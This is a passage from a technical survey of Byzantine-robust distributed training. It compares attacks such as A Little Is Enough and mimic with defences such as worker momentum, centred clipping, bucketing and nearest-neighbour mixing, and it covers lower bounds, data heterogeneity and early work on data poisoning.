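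Krum also did worst in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), under a "Double Attack". With 10% of the workers corrupt, Krum's accuracy was 5.0%, compared with 39.7% for the trimmed mean, 39.9% for Bulyan and 42.1% for the paper's own method, FedLAW. With 40% corrupt, the trimmed mean fell to 29.2% and Bulyan to 24.8%, while FedLAW reached 38.0%. The comparison at 40% is unfair to Bulyan, whose limit is a quarter of the workers. At 10%, which is well within that limit, Bulyan was only 2.2 points below FedLAW.

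Tests on easy datasets give more favourable results. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) reports that with 20 to 30% of the workers corrupt, every baseline had an accuracy above 98% on MNIST and 88 to 90% on Fashion-MNIST. The baselines included the geometric median and plain averaging, but not Krum, which the paper leaves out as too unstable. With 40% corrupt, the geometric median fell to about 88% on MNIST. With 50% corrupt, where no rule can offer a guarantee, it reached only 37.5% on Fashion-MNIST. Plain averaging did about as well as the robust rules, so the attack cannot have included the very long vectors that easily defeat it. The tests are therefore weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

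Each of these comparisons comes from a paper that proposes a rival defence, and its authors chose the attacks and settings. The same is true of Lee and colleagues' claim that their filter neutralises many existing attacks with only a marginal loss of accuracy when there is no attack. An attacker who knew the new rule could design an attack against it, as Fang and colleagues did for Krum and the trimmed mean, and that attack might succeed even if the rule withstood the attacks tested in the paper.

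Tests on language models are rare and small. Bolatov and colleagues trained a model of about 0.4 million parameters to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, with three of 20 workers corrupt. Under the A Little Is Enough attack with z = 1, their method reached a perplexity of 10.6 to 10.7, down from above 60 before training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely characters that would make the next one as hard to predict. The workers used momentum, and the server mixed neighbouring vectors before applying a robust rule, so the test does not show how well a robust rule works alone.

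A NeurIPS reviewer complained in 2019 that a few small models were far from enough to validate A Little Is Enough. The thresholds in the table for 25 workers do not depend on the number of parameters, so a large model is not automatically safer or more vulnerable. They depend on the ratio of noise to gradient, which could rise or fall in larger training runs. Baruch and colleagues found that the harder of their two tasks was easier to attack, but large training runs can also use much larger batches, which reduce the noise.

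## Why does it matter whether the server remembers earlier rounds?

Small shifts like those in the A Little Is Enough attack are hard to detect in any single round but easy to detect over many, because the attacker's push accumulates while the errors of honest workers largely cancel.

Suppose the noise in an honest gradient has length σ, and a corrupt worker adds a constant shift of 0.3σ to its gradients. Over T rounds, independent noise adds up to about σ√T, but the shift adds up to 0.3σT. The total shift is smaller than the total noise at first, but overtakes it after about 11 rounds. It is about 3 times as large after 100 rounds and about 30 times as large after 10,000. A shift half as large would take four times as long to overtake the noise.

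The damage accumulates over rounds, so a bias too small to notice in one round can move the model far before the true gradient grows large enough to offset the bias.

### A floor for every rule that ignores who sent what

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no rule that judges each round separately can solve this problem. Their theorem covers all permutation-invariant methods, which give the same result even if the workers' names are shuffled in every round. These include averaging, Krum, Bulyan, the medians and the trimmed mean, as well as any method in which the server stores every vector it receives but not who sent it.

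The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The loss is smooth and μ-strongly convex, so it curves upwards at least as steeply as μ‖x‖²/2.
- Honest gradients are independent and unbiased, with variance at most σ².
- The attacker is omniscient and controls the same workers throughout.
- At least 4(1 + ln T) workers are corrupt, where T is the number of rounds.

Let α = f/n be the fraction of corrupt workers. For any permutation-invariant method, there is a loss function whose expected value after T rounds exceeds its minimum by at least a constant times ασ²/μ.

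The proof describes two cases that the server cannot tell apart. In an example with 1,000 workers, up to 240 may be corrupt, with σ = 1 and μ = 1.

In the honest case, no worker is corrupt and the loss is x²/2 − 0.2x, which has its minimum at x = 0.2. Each worker sends x with probability 96% or x − 5 with probability 4%. The average is the true gradient, x − 0.2, and the variance is 0.96. About 40 workers send x − 5 in each round.

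In the attacked case, the loss is x²/2, with its minimum at 0, and the 760 honest workers always send x. The attacker draws a random number with the same distribution as the number of outliers in the honest case and has that many corrupt workers send x − 5.

The server receives the same mix of vectors in both cases, so it has to respond the same way. Wherever it settles, it is at least 0.1 from one of the two minima. In general, the minima are σ√(α/6)/μ apart.

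A server that kept records could easily tell the honest case from the attacked one. After 100 rounds of the honest case, each worker has sent x − 5 about four times. After 100 rounds of the attacked case, 760 workers have never sent it and the other 240 have sent it about 17 times each.

The assumption about the number of corrupt workers ensures that the attacker almost never runs out of them. For small groups, it limits the theorem to short runs. With 20 corrupt workers, the theorem covers at most 54 rounds, and with five it covers only one. But the floor also appears in small groups under particular rules. In the earlier example with four corrupt workers out of 20, the median stalled near 0.32σ.

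The paper's abstract claims that attackers can eventually cause divergence, but the theorem establishes only a lasting error. This error becomes unbounded only as μ goes to zero and the loss becomes flatter.

### Momentum computed by the workers

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is for each worker to send its momentum instead of its latest gradient:

mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁

Here gₜ is the worker's new gradient and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, the momentum averages roughly the last ten gradients, and with β = 0.99 roughly the last hundred. If the noise is independent from round to round, its variance settles at

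σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β)

so the typical noise falls from σ to 0.23σ with β = 0.9 and to 0.07σ with β = 0.99. The attacker has to hide within this smaller spread. In the example with the median, training would stall near 0.023σ instead of 0.32σ if the workers used β = 0.99.

The workers must do this averaging before the server combines their vectors. If the server instead applied momentum to the combined update, every update would already contain the attacker's bias, and averaging would preserve it. Server-side momentum is also permutation-invariant, so the theorem applies to it.

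The drawback of momentum is that old gradients describe places the model has already left. The step size γ therefore has to be small enough that the true gradient changes little while the workers average. In the convergence proof, the weight on each new gradient, 1 − β, equals 8Lγ. Longer runs use smaller steps and a β closer to 1, so the noise among honest momentums goes to zero and the error floor disappears. After T rounds, the average of ‖g‖² is at most of order

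σ√((1/n + α)/T).

This is the usual rate for distributed SGD when no workers are corrupt. If 10 of 100 workers are corrupt, 1/n + α rises from 0.01 to 0.11, so reaching the same accuracy takes about 11 times as many rounds, ignoring constants.

### Centred clipping

This rate requires an aggregation rule whose error vanishes as the share of corrupt workers goes to zero. Krum and the medians don't qualify, because they can miss the honest average even when no worker is corrupt. Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrated this on a version of MNIST in which each class had half as many images as the one before. With 16 honest workers and mini-batches of one image, rules based on the median or the geometric median reached only 75% accuracy, the share of images in the two largest classes, because the gradients from rare classes looked like outliers.

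They proposed a rule called centred clipping:

1. The server starts from v, its combined vector from the previous round.
2. It computes the difference mᵢ − v for each worker and shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to length τ.
3. It averages the n differences and adds the result to v.

The server uses the new v as its update. It can repeat the procedure, but one pass is usually enough. The computation grows in proportion to n, whereas Krum's grows with n². A plain cap on gradient length slows training by shortening honest gradients, but centred clipping leaves them unchanged once v is close to them.

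The proof covers corrupt shares up to 10%. Let ρ² be a bound on the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. After l passes, the expected squared error is at most

3(9.7α)ˡ × (the initial squared error) + 4,000αρ².

With 1% of the workers corrupt, each pass shrinks the first term about tenfold. With 10% corrupt, each pass shrinks it by only 3%, and the second term is 400ρ², which is far too large to be useful. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants.

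The clipping radius τ limits how far the attacker can hold v from the honest workers' average. If the server clips no honest vectors, the corrupt workers together push v with a force of at most fτ, and the honest workers pull it back with a force of n − f times its distance from their average. These forces balance at a distance of at most fτ/(n − f). Momentum helps because it brings the honest vectors closer together, which allows a smaller τ.

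In the main experiments, 25 workers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 under four attacks, including A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation. Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule. Centred clipping did best in almost all the tests and performed nearly as well as training without an attack. The main text gives the number of corrupt workers as five for most attacks, but the appendix gives it as 11, which is consistent with the appendix's attack strength of z ≈ 1.06.

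These attacks may have favoured centred clipping. With a large radius, the rule is close to plain averaging, which handles short forged vectors relatively well. In the inner product attack, 11 workers sent −0.1 times the honest average, and plain averaging would still have moved in the right direction, at about half speed. The default radius was 100, which the researchers scaled down in proportion to 1 − β when they used momentum in the form above. Without momentum, 11 corrupt workers could send long vectors against the gradient and hold v about 79 away from the honest average, which is a much stronger attack than those in the main experiments.

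### Momentum with other rules

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault independently proposed worker momentum in a 2021 paper. In extensive experiments, it helped several robust rules withstand the same two attacks, but they did not prove why. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) gives a proof for six rules, including the medians, the trimmed mean and a variant of Krum, with any number of corrupt workers below half.

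Their condition on the rule is that its output lies within λ times the largest distance between two honest vectors from the honest average. No rule can have λ below f/(n − f), and MDA, the average of the most compact group, achieves twice that. With worker momentum and suitable step sizes, the expected squared gradient is then at most of order

σ√((1/(n − f) + λ²(n − f))/T)

which goes to zero as training continues.

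However, the bound is loose. For MDA with four corrupt workers out of 20, λ is 0.5 and the expression in the inner brackets is about 4.06, compared with 1 for a single honest machine. The theorem therefore shows that training converges under attack, but not that it converges faster than on one honest machine.

The experiments are more encouraging. Farhadkhani and colleagues trained models 7,560 times on three image datasets, with four attacks and six values of β. In the tests they highlight, five of 15 workers were corrupt on MNIST and five of 25 on CIFAR-10. With β = 0.99, the six rules consistently reached about the same accuracy as training without an attack. Without momentum, the A Little Is Enough attack could do serious damage. But a rule that failed the λ condition did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without momentum, so momentum alone was not enough.

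Centred clipping was less reliable here than in its creators' tests. Raising β to 0.99 protected it from the A Little Is Enough attack but made it much worse when corrupt workers trained on false labels. It could do well at other settings, such as β = 0.9. Farhadkhani and colleagues also object that the server needs to know the size of the noise to choose the clipping radius.

### Excluding workers whose record drifts

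The server can also keep the records itself. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018), proposed a method for convex losses that permanently excludes workers whose totals drift away from the others'. In each round, the server makes three checks on each worker:

- It adds up all the gradients the worker has sent and compares the total with a typical worker's.
- It multiplies each gradient by the model's displacement from its starting point (an inner product), adds up the results and compares that total with the median.
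- It compares the worker's latest gradient with a typical one.

The second total catches a worker that pushes the model one way early on and the opposite way later. Its gradients might add up to a normal-looking sum, but they would still do harm because the model's parameters were different each time.

Alistarh and colleagues assume that the noise in an honest gradient never exceeds some length V. Over T rounds, the sum of an honest worker's gradients then strays from the true sum by at most about V√T, up to a logarithmic factor, and the server sets its thresholds accordingly. A corrupt worker can stay in the group only if its average push per round is about V/√T or less. If a share α of the workers do this, they raise the final loss by at most about αDV/√T, where D is a bound on the distance from the starting point to the solution.

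Setting this equal to a target error ε gives T = α²D²V²/ε². Leaving out D, V, logarithmic factors and a smaller term, the number of rounds needed is

1/(ε²n) + α²/ε².

The first term applies to ordinary SGD with n workers, and the attack adds the second. Alistarh and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better, even when the model has only one parameter and the server remembers every earlier round.

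The lower bound uses a linear loss, and the server must determine whether it slopes up or down. If the slope is ε/D, reversing it changes each honest worker's average gradient over T rounds by about ε/D, while the noise in that average is about V/√T. The reversal therefore noticeably changes the records of only a fraction of the workers, about ε√T/(DV). If that fraction is below α, the corrupt workers can offset this change and hide the direction of the slope.

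The α² term is small when few workers are corrupt, but it limits the benefit of adding machines. The table shows how many times faster training is than on one honest machine, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Workers | None corrupt | 1% corrupt | 10% corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 909 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 99 |

The attack doubles the training time when √n of the n workers are corrupt. If the corrupt share α stays fixed, the speedup cannot exceed 1/α², however many workers join.

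Karimireddy and colleagues' rate contains α where this one has α², so it guarantees a speedup of at most a factor of 10 when 10% of workers are corrupt. The difference comes from the assumptions about noise. If only the variance is bounded, a few honest vectors can be as far as σ/√α from the true gradient. Corrupt workers can imitate them and shift the average by α × σ/√α = σ√α, which is ασ² when squared. If no honest error exceeds V, the shift is at most αV, or α²V² when squared. Karimireddy and colleagues consider a strict limit on noise unrealistic, since it excludes even Gaussian noise.

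The method of Alistarh and colleagues applies only to convex losses, and they did not test it. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* describes its successor, SafeguardSGD, which works for neural networks. The server tracks each worker's total over a short window and a long one, and removes workers whose totals deviate too far. It needs about (α² + 1/n)/ε⁴ rounds to reduce the gradient's length to ε. If random noise is added and the number of rounds also grows with d, the method can escape saddle points, where the gradient vanishes but the loss still slopes down nearby, and reach an approximate local minimum.

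SafeguardSGD uses a worker's vector before deciding whether to exclude the worker. Karimireddy and colleagues exploited this by having four of ten workers send random vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸. The server excluded those workers from the next round onwards, but training never recovered from the first update. Centred clipping withstood the same attack. SafeguardSGD's weakness is easy to fix by comparing each new gradient with a typical one before using it, as the 2018 method did.

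### Variable curvature and asynchronous workers

The momentum guarantees above assume L-smoothness, which limits how sharply the loss can curve. Even x⁴ violates it. Bolatov and colleagues allow the curvature to grow in proportion to the gradient, and rescale the server's combined momentum to a fixed length. If honest workers share the same data, the smallest expected gradient length over K rounds then falls as K^(−1/4), the same rate as before. For a run of 10,000 rounds, the theorem's β is about 0.99, though the experiments used 0.9.

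The same method becomes a robust version of Muon, a recent optimiser for neural network weight matrices, if it uses a different measure of length. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) also applies a robust rule to the workers' momentums. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) has workers average their gradients twice and send only compressed changes to save bandwidth.

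All these methods train in rounds, so the server has to wait for slow workers. *Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates* (Paul, Roy and colleagues, 2026) introduces FAR-SIGN, a method without rounds. Each worker reports the slope of the loss along assigned directions whenever it is ready. The server keeps a running average for each worker and direction, and uses only the average's sign to choose which way to step, so a corrupt worker can reverse a step but cannot make it longer.

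The server needs the average over rounds because a single report can have the wrong sign. If a worker's slope estimates are −1 nine times out of ten and 20 otherwise, their mean is 1.1, but 90% of them are negative. FAR-SIGN updates its averages faster than it moves the model, so the honest workers' averages keep up with the true slope. If every worker reports on all coordinates, it converges at close to the usual rate as long as fewer than half the workers are corrupt.

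In tests on MNIST with 24% of the workers corrupt, FAR-SIGN reached 80% accuracy in 11 to 37 seconds, compared with 223 to 420 seconds for the fastest robust aggregation method. However, its final accuracy without an attack was 89.6%, which is low for MNIST, and the workers held nearly identical data. When every worker reports on all coordinates, the server has to store one number per worker for each parameter, or 100 billion numbers for 100 workers and a billion parameters. Worker momentum removes the need for this storage on the server because each worker stores only its own average.

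### What memory does not cure

A worker's history is useful only if the worker stays honest or stays corrupt. If the attacker could control different workers in every round, even a server with perfect records could not tell apart the two cases in the impossibility proof, and no method could guarantee convergence to the optimum. The same problem arises if an excluded attacker can rejoin under a new name. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance.

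Memory can also prolong the effects of a temporary fault. With β = 0.99, if a fault makes a worker's momentum 1,000 times too long, it takes almost 700 rounds to return to its normal length. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) addresses changes in which workers send corrupt gradients by using a shorter history, whose expected length grows only with the logarithm of T.

An attacker can also do damage before the server has enough evidence to exclude it. With 100 workers, 10,000 rounds and 99% confidence, Alistarh and colleagues' threshold for a worker's total is about 1,840V. A corrupt worker could therefore push by V in the same direction for more than 1,800 rounds before the server excluded it. With a convex loss, later rounds can undo the damage, but in a neural network the push might determine which local minimum training reaches.

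Both momentum and running totals rely on the errors in honest workers' gradients changing from round to round. If honest workers hold different data, each one's gradient differs from the others in the same direction every round, as an attacker's does, and averaging over time does not remove the difference.

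## What changes when honest workers hold different data?

Honest workers that hold different data send different gradients, which is called heterogeneity. It is small in a data centre where all machines sample from one dataset, but it can be large in federated learning, for example when hospitals with different kinds of patients train a model together.

Let gᵢ be the true gradient of worker i's own loss and g the average of gᵢ over the honest workers. The usual measure of heterogeneity is a number G² such that, for every setting of the parameters,

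(1/(n − f)) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ G²

where the sum covers the honest workers. A larger mini-batch brings a worker's estimate closer to gᵢ, not to g, and so does momentum. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues bound the squared gradient for robust training with momentum. As the number of rounds grows, the terms that depend on sampling noise go to zero, but a term of 36κG² remains, where κ is the robustness coefficient.

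Heterogeneity also changes the goal of training. A corrupt worker can hide its data or invent some, so the server can at best minimise the average loss of the honest workers. That average depends on which workers are honest, and the server doesn't have that information.

### Two explanations for the same gradients

Suppose that 20 workers train a model with one parameter, and four of them are corrupt. In every round, 16 workers send x and the other four send x − 1. There are two possible explanations:

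- The four workers that send x − 1 are honest but have unusual data, and four of the other 16 are corrupt. The average honest gradient is then x − 0.25, so the honest workers' loss has its minimum at x = 0.25.
- The four workers that send x − 1 are corrupt. All the honest workers then send x, and the minimum is at 0.

The server receives the same vectors from the same workers in both cases, so it must do the same thing. Wherever it stops, it is at least 0.125 from one of the two minima. Section 3 used the same numbers to bound the error in a single round. Here the error lasts for the whole run, and keeping records of the workers' behaviour doesn't help, because each worker behaves the same way in both cases.

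Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, used an argument of this kind to prove that no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below a constant times (f/n)G². (Their proof also bounds the excess loss, but it drops a factor of ½, so that bound should be half as large.) Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give a version that, in the simplest case, puts the floor at

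¼ · f/(n − 2f) · G².

In the example, G² is 0.1875 and f/(n − 2f) is one-third, so the floor is 0.125², or about 0.0156. A robust rule with the smallest possible κ would guarantee a floor of f/(n − 2f) · G², which is four times as high. The server therefore has little room to improve on that guarantee, however it processes the gradients.

### Why the tolerable share falls below one half

A fixed G² is often unrealistic. Allouah and colleagues give an example with two workers who fit the model "prediction = x × input" by least squares. The first worker has one example, with input 1 and target 0, so its gradient is x. The second has one example, with input 0, so its gradient is always 0. The variance between the two gradients is x²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² when x is large enough.

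They therefore allow the variance to grow with the average gradient:

(1/(n − f)) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ G² + h²‖g‖²

(They write B for what is here h.) In the least-squares example, the average gradient is x/2, so the inequality holds with G = 0 and h = 1. They proved that an algorithm can offer a guarantee only if

f/n < 1/(2 + h²)

and that the floor on the squared gradient is then at least

¼ · f/(n − (2 + h²)f) · G².

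The table gives both limits, with the floor calculated for 20 workers, four of them corrupt.

| h² | Corrupt share must be below | Squared gradient may stay as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.083G² |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.125G² |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.25G² |
| 3 | 1/5 | no limit |

The last row follows from a simple example. Suppose a parameter matters only for a rare feature, and 12 of the 20 workers have no examples of it, so their gradient for this parameter is always 0. Four workers send x and four send x − z, where z may be any number. If the workers sending x are corrupt, the honest loss has its minimum at z. If those sending x − z are corrupt, the minimum is at 0. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so it can't tell which minimum is correct, and the error has no limit because z can be arbitrarily large. The honest workers are a large majority overall, but only four of them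 have examples of the rare feature, and four corrupt workers can contradict them. In either case, 12 honest gradients are 0 and four are not, which makes the variance exactly three times the squared average, so h² = 3.

For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that h² is at most 2L/μ − 1, where L is the sharpest curvature of any worker's loss and μ is the constant in the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition for the average loss. If L/μ = 10, this bound gives h² = 19, and the guarantee holds only when fewer than one worker in 21 is corrupt. The true h² may be much smaller. If the parameters stay within a bounded region, h can also be set to zero by choosing a larger G². The limit on the fraction of corrupt workers then returns to one half, but the floor may be too high for the guarantee to be useful. When the researchers estimated both versions for a classifier trained on MNIST, the floor with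 h = 0 was extremely large in comparison.

Known rules tolerate less heterogeneity than the theorem allows, because their guarantee requires κh² < 1. With four corrupt workers out of 20, κ is at most 1 for the Huber-type rule, so the guarantee holds if h² is below 1. For the trimmed mean, κ is at most 2.67, so the guarantee holds if h² is below 0.375. Heterogeneity also slows training under these guarantees, multiplying its speed by 1 − κh². Whether a better method could avoid this slowdown is an open question.

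In one experiment, ten honest workers each held images of a single MNIST digit, and between one and nine corrupt workers reversed their gradients. Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians all failed once there were four or more corrupt workers, which is more than a quarter of the total. All four rules used nearest-neighbour mixing, a defence described below. The result fits the formula, which gives a limit of a quarter for h² = 2, but it does not show that every other rule would have failed too.

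### Copying an honest worker

An attacker can exploit differences between honest workers' data without sending unusual gradients. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed the mimic attack, in which every corrupt worker copies the gradient of the same honest worker. Each copy is a real gradient, so no test that examines one vector at a time can detect it.

Suppose that eight honest workers send the gradient x − 1 and eight send x + 1, so that their average loss has its minimum at 0. Four corrupt workers copy the gradient x − 1. The median of the 20 values is then x − 1, so training settles at 1 and ignores the eight honest workers that send x + 1. Krum also selects x − 1. Plain averaging gives x − 0.2, so training settles at 0.2.

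To choose a worker to copy, the attacker watches the honest gradients for about one pass through the data, finds the direction in which they vary most, and picks a worker whose gradients lie far along that direction. An attacker without access to the honest gradients could get a similar effect by computing a gradient from one dataset of its own and having all the corrupt workers send it.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with 25 workers, five of them corrupt. In the runs with different data, they sorted the images by label before dividing them, so each honest worker had images of only one or two digits. The table shows test accuracy, and its last column shows the effect of bucketing, their proposed defence.

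| Rule | Same data | Different data | Different data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |

Copying did almost no harm when the workers had the same data, but Krum lost more than half its accuracy when they had different data. Averaging did best because five copies among 25 gradients of ordinary length cannot move the average far, though a single long vector still could.

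### Mixing gradients before aggregation

Krum and the medians fail under the mimic attack because they look for a typical gradient, and there may not be one. Bucketing makes the gradients more alike before the rule sees them:

1. In each round, the server shuffles the n vectors and divides them into buckets of s.
2. It averages the vectors in each bucket.
3. It applies an ordinary robust rule to the bucket averages.

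Averaging vectors in buckets of s reduces the expected squared distance between honest averages by a factor of s, but one corrupt vector corrupts its whole bucket. With 25 workers and buckets of two, five corrupt workers can corrupt five of the 13 buckets. With buckets of three, they can corrupt five of nine, which is a majority. Large buckets are therefore safe only when few workers are corrupt.

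If the server chooses s to match the fraction of corrupt workers, the average squared error is at most on the order of f/n times the squared distance between honest gradients. This holds for Krum if fewer than a quarter of the workers are corrupt, and for the geometric median if fewer than half are. The resulting error floor has the same order as the lower bound. For the coordinate-wise median, the proven bound on the error also grows with the number of parameters.

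Bucketing also makes Krum draw more evenly on the workers. In a test with 20 workers, some of which trained on false labels, Krum without bucketing almost always selected a corrupt worker's update. With larger buckets, it drew on the honest workers more equally.

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues object that this protection depends on luck, since an unfavourable shuffle can leave the honest gradients far apart. Their alternative is nearest-neighbour mixing, the step mentioned in section 3 that replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, including itself. With four corrupt workers in 20, each average covers 16 vectors, and any two averages share at least 12 of them, so the results are similar without any shuffling. If a rule has coefficient κ, mixing first gives a coefficient of at most

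8f(κ + 1)/(n − f).

With one corrupt worker in 100, Krum's bound falls from about 5.9 to about 0.56. The cost is comparable to Krum's.

One experiment compared the two methods on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them corrupt, and very uneven data. The workers used momentum. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy over five attacks: A Little Is Enough, inner product manipulation, reversed gradients, false labels and mimic. Without an attack, averaging reached 98.0% accuracy.

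| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

With bucketing, the median and the trimmed mean give the same result because the 17 workers fill nine buckets, and discarding four values from each end leaves only the median. Bucketing still worked well against the mimic attack, with all four rules reaching at least 94%. Its low scores come from two other attacks, A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation.

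Nearest-neighbour mixing clearly had the highest worst-case accuracy, although it was not best against every attack. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. These figures are the highest accuracy at any point in each run, so accuracy could have collapsed later without changing them. The theory does not explain the gain from mixing, because with four corrupt workers in 17 the bound for mixing is higher than Krum's own.

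### When one model suits everyone

The error floor disappears if G = 0, which means all honest gradients vanish at the same point. This can happen if a model has enough parameters to fit every honest worker's data. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the optimum despite corrupt workers, provided h² is small compared with n/f. In their experiments, h² fell as they made the network larger.

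They consider this condition realistic for modern networks. It fails if two honest workers give the same input different labels, since no model can fit both labels. Even when the condition holds, the share of corrupt workers that can be tolerated is still limited. In the rare-feature example, all the honest gradients vanish at the same point, yet four corrupt workers in 20 could still cause an unlimited error.

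Similarity between losses can also reduce the number of communication rounds. Gaucher and colleagues consider a server with its own loss function, whose curvature is close to that of the honest workers' average loss. The server uses this function to predict how the gradient will change as the model moves, so it can take a much longer step between exchanges with the workers. On a strongly convex loss, the number of rounds is proportional to L/μ for ordinary gradient descent and to Δ/μ for their method, PIGS, where Δ measures the difference in curvature between the two losses. If Δ is a tenth of L, PIGS needs about a tenth as many rounds, though the server does more computation in each one.

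They also present an accelerated method that does not need the honest workers' losses to be similar and takes about √(L/μ) rounds. In the worst case, it tolerates a corrupt share of order (μ/L)^1.5, compared with μ/L for gradient descent. With L/μ = 100 and ignoring constants, it needs 10 rounds where gradient descent needs 100, but it tolerates only one corrupt worker in 1,000 instead of one in 100. It reaches the same error floor up to a constant, because faster convergence does not help the server identify the honest workers.

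### Giving several workers the same data

If the server controls the data, it can reduce heterogeneity. Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026) propose a method called LAD in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*. Every worker stores the whole dataset, divided into as many subsets as there are workers. In each round, the server randomly assigns d subsets to each worker in an overlapping cyclic pattern. Each worker computes a gradient for each of its assigned subsets and sends their average, and the server combines these averages with a robust rule.

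With n subsets, the expected squared distance between a worker's average and the full gradient is

(G²/d) · (n − d)/(n − 1)

where G² is now the variance between the subsets' gradients. For 20 workers, it falls to 0.47G² with d = 2, to 0.21G² with d = 4 and to zero with d = 20. The floor falls roughly in proportion, but each worker does d times as much computation. With d = 20, every worker processes all the data, and there is no gain from sharing the work.

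The random assignment also stops a worker's gradient from differing from the others in the same direction every round. Momentum can then average out the difference, as it does with sampling noise.

More repetition can remove the error altogether. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy (2020) explain in *ByzShield* that DRACO recovers the exact gradient if at least 2f + 1 workers compute each part of it, where f is the number of corrupt workers. Four corrupt workers therefore require nine copies of each part. LAD with d = 9 would require about as much computation from each worker and still leave a variance of 0.06G², so it makes most sense when the workers can compute only a few copies.

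ByzShield also uses fewer copies than DRACO. The server takes a majority vote on each part of the gradient, then applies the coordinate-wise median to the winners. If three workers compute each part, an attacker must control two of them to corrupt it. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy assign the work so that any small group of workers has few parts in common, which limits the damage even if the attacker knows the assignment. In their simulations, this reduced the share of corrupted gradients by an average of 36% compared with earlier methods. The vote works only if honest workers return identical numbers, or if the server allows for small rounding differences.

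None of these methods suits federated learning, which is meant to leave data with its owners. Li and colleagues raised this objection to DRACO in *RSA*, an early attempt to handle workers with different data. RSA has each worker train its own copy of the model and adds a penalty that pulls the copies towards the server's. In the simplest version, the server uses only the sign of each difference between its parameters and a worker's, so a corrupt worker gains nothing by sending an extreme value. The convergence proof requires strongly convex losses, which rules out most neural networks.

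### Outliers and minorities

A rule that discards outliers may discard honest workers whose data comes from an unusual group of people. If one hospital in 20 treats most of the patients with a rare disease, its gradients will look like outliers because they carry valuable information about the disease that the other hospitals' gradients mostly lack.

Karimireddy and colleagues showed that this can happen with no attacker. They used an uneven version of MNIST like the one in section 6, with each digit about half as common as the one before, but sorted the images by label. Averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for Krum, 82.6% for the geometric median and 80.4% for the coordinate-wise median. Models trained with the last three methods learned only the two or three most common digits. The test images were just as unevenly distributed, so these figures understate the harm. A model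 that knew three digits perfectly and the other seven not at all would score almost 88%.

Larger batches can prevent this failure when the workers share the same data, but not when only a few workers hold the rare digits. Bucketing raised the accuracy of the three rules to between 93% and 97%. Centred clipping matched averaging without bucketing.

Better rules can reduce this harm but cannot eliminate it while also protecting against attackers. In the example with 16 workers that send x and four that send x − 1, a server that settles at 0 ignores the four workers. A server that settles at 0.25 takes their data into account, which is fair if they are honest, but it also lets four attackers move the model by the same amount. The operator's choice of f therefore sets how large an honest group the server may have to ignore. An operator who sets f = 4 as a precaution, when no worker is corrupt,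 risks ignoring any group of up to four honest workers.

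## Can poisoned training data do the same damage as forged gradients?

In the previous section's example, four corrupt workers sent the gradient x − 1. A worker that follows the protocol sends the same gradient if its only training example is the number 1 and its loss is (x − 1)²/2. An attacker who could corrupt only training data would therefore have moved the model just as far. Other gradient attacks are harder to reproduce with poisoned data, because there may be no valid training example that produces a very long vector, and because data fixed before training cannot change in response to the honest workers.

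### Data poisoning before distributed SGD

Research on corrupt data is much older than research on corrupt gradients. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988), Kearns and Li studied training data in which each example has probability β of being replaced by one that an adversary chooses. They proved that for almost any learning problem, no method can guarantee an error rate below ε unless β is less than ε/(1 + ε).

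The limit comes from rare inputs. Suppose 2,000 honest examples include 100 correctly labeled copies of one rare input, and an attacker adds 100 more copies with the wrong label. The learner then has equal evidence for both labels. If it chooses the wrong one, it misclassifies 5% of honest inputs, although the attacker supplied only 4.8% of the data. As in the rare-feature example, an honest majority overall does not help with inputs that few honest examples cover.

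*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced a taxonomy of attacks that researchers still use. It separates attacks on training from attacks that only probe a finished model, and targeted attacks from indiscriminate ones. It also separates integrity attacks, which let particular harmful inputs through, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. Stopping SGD from converging is an indiscriminate availability attack on training.

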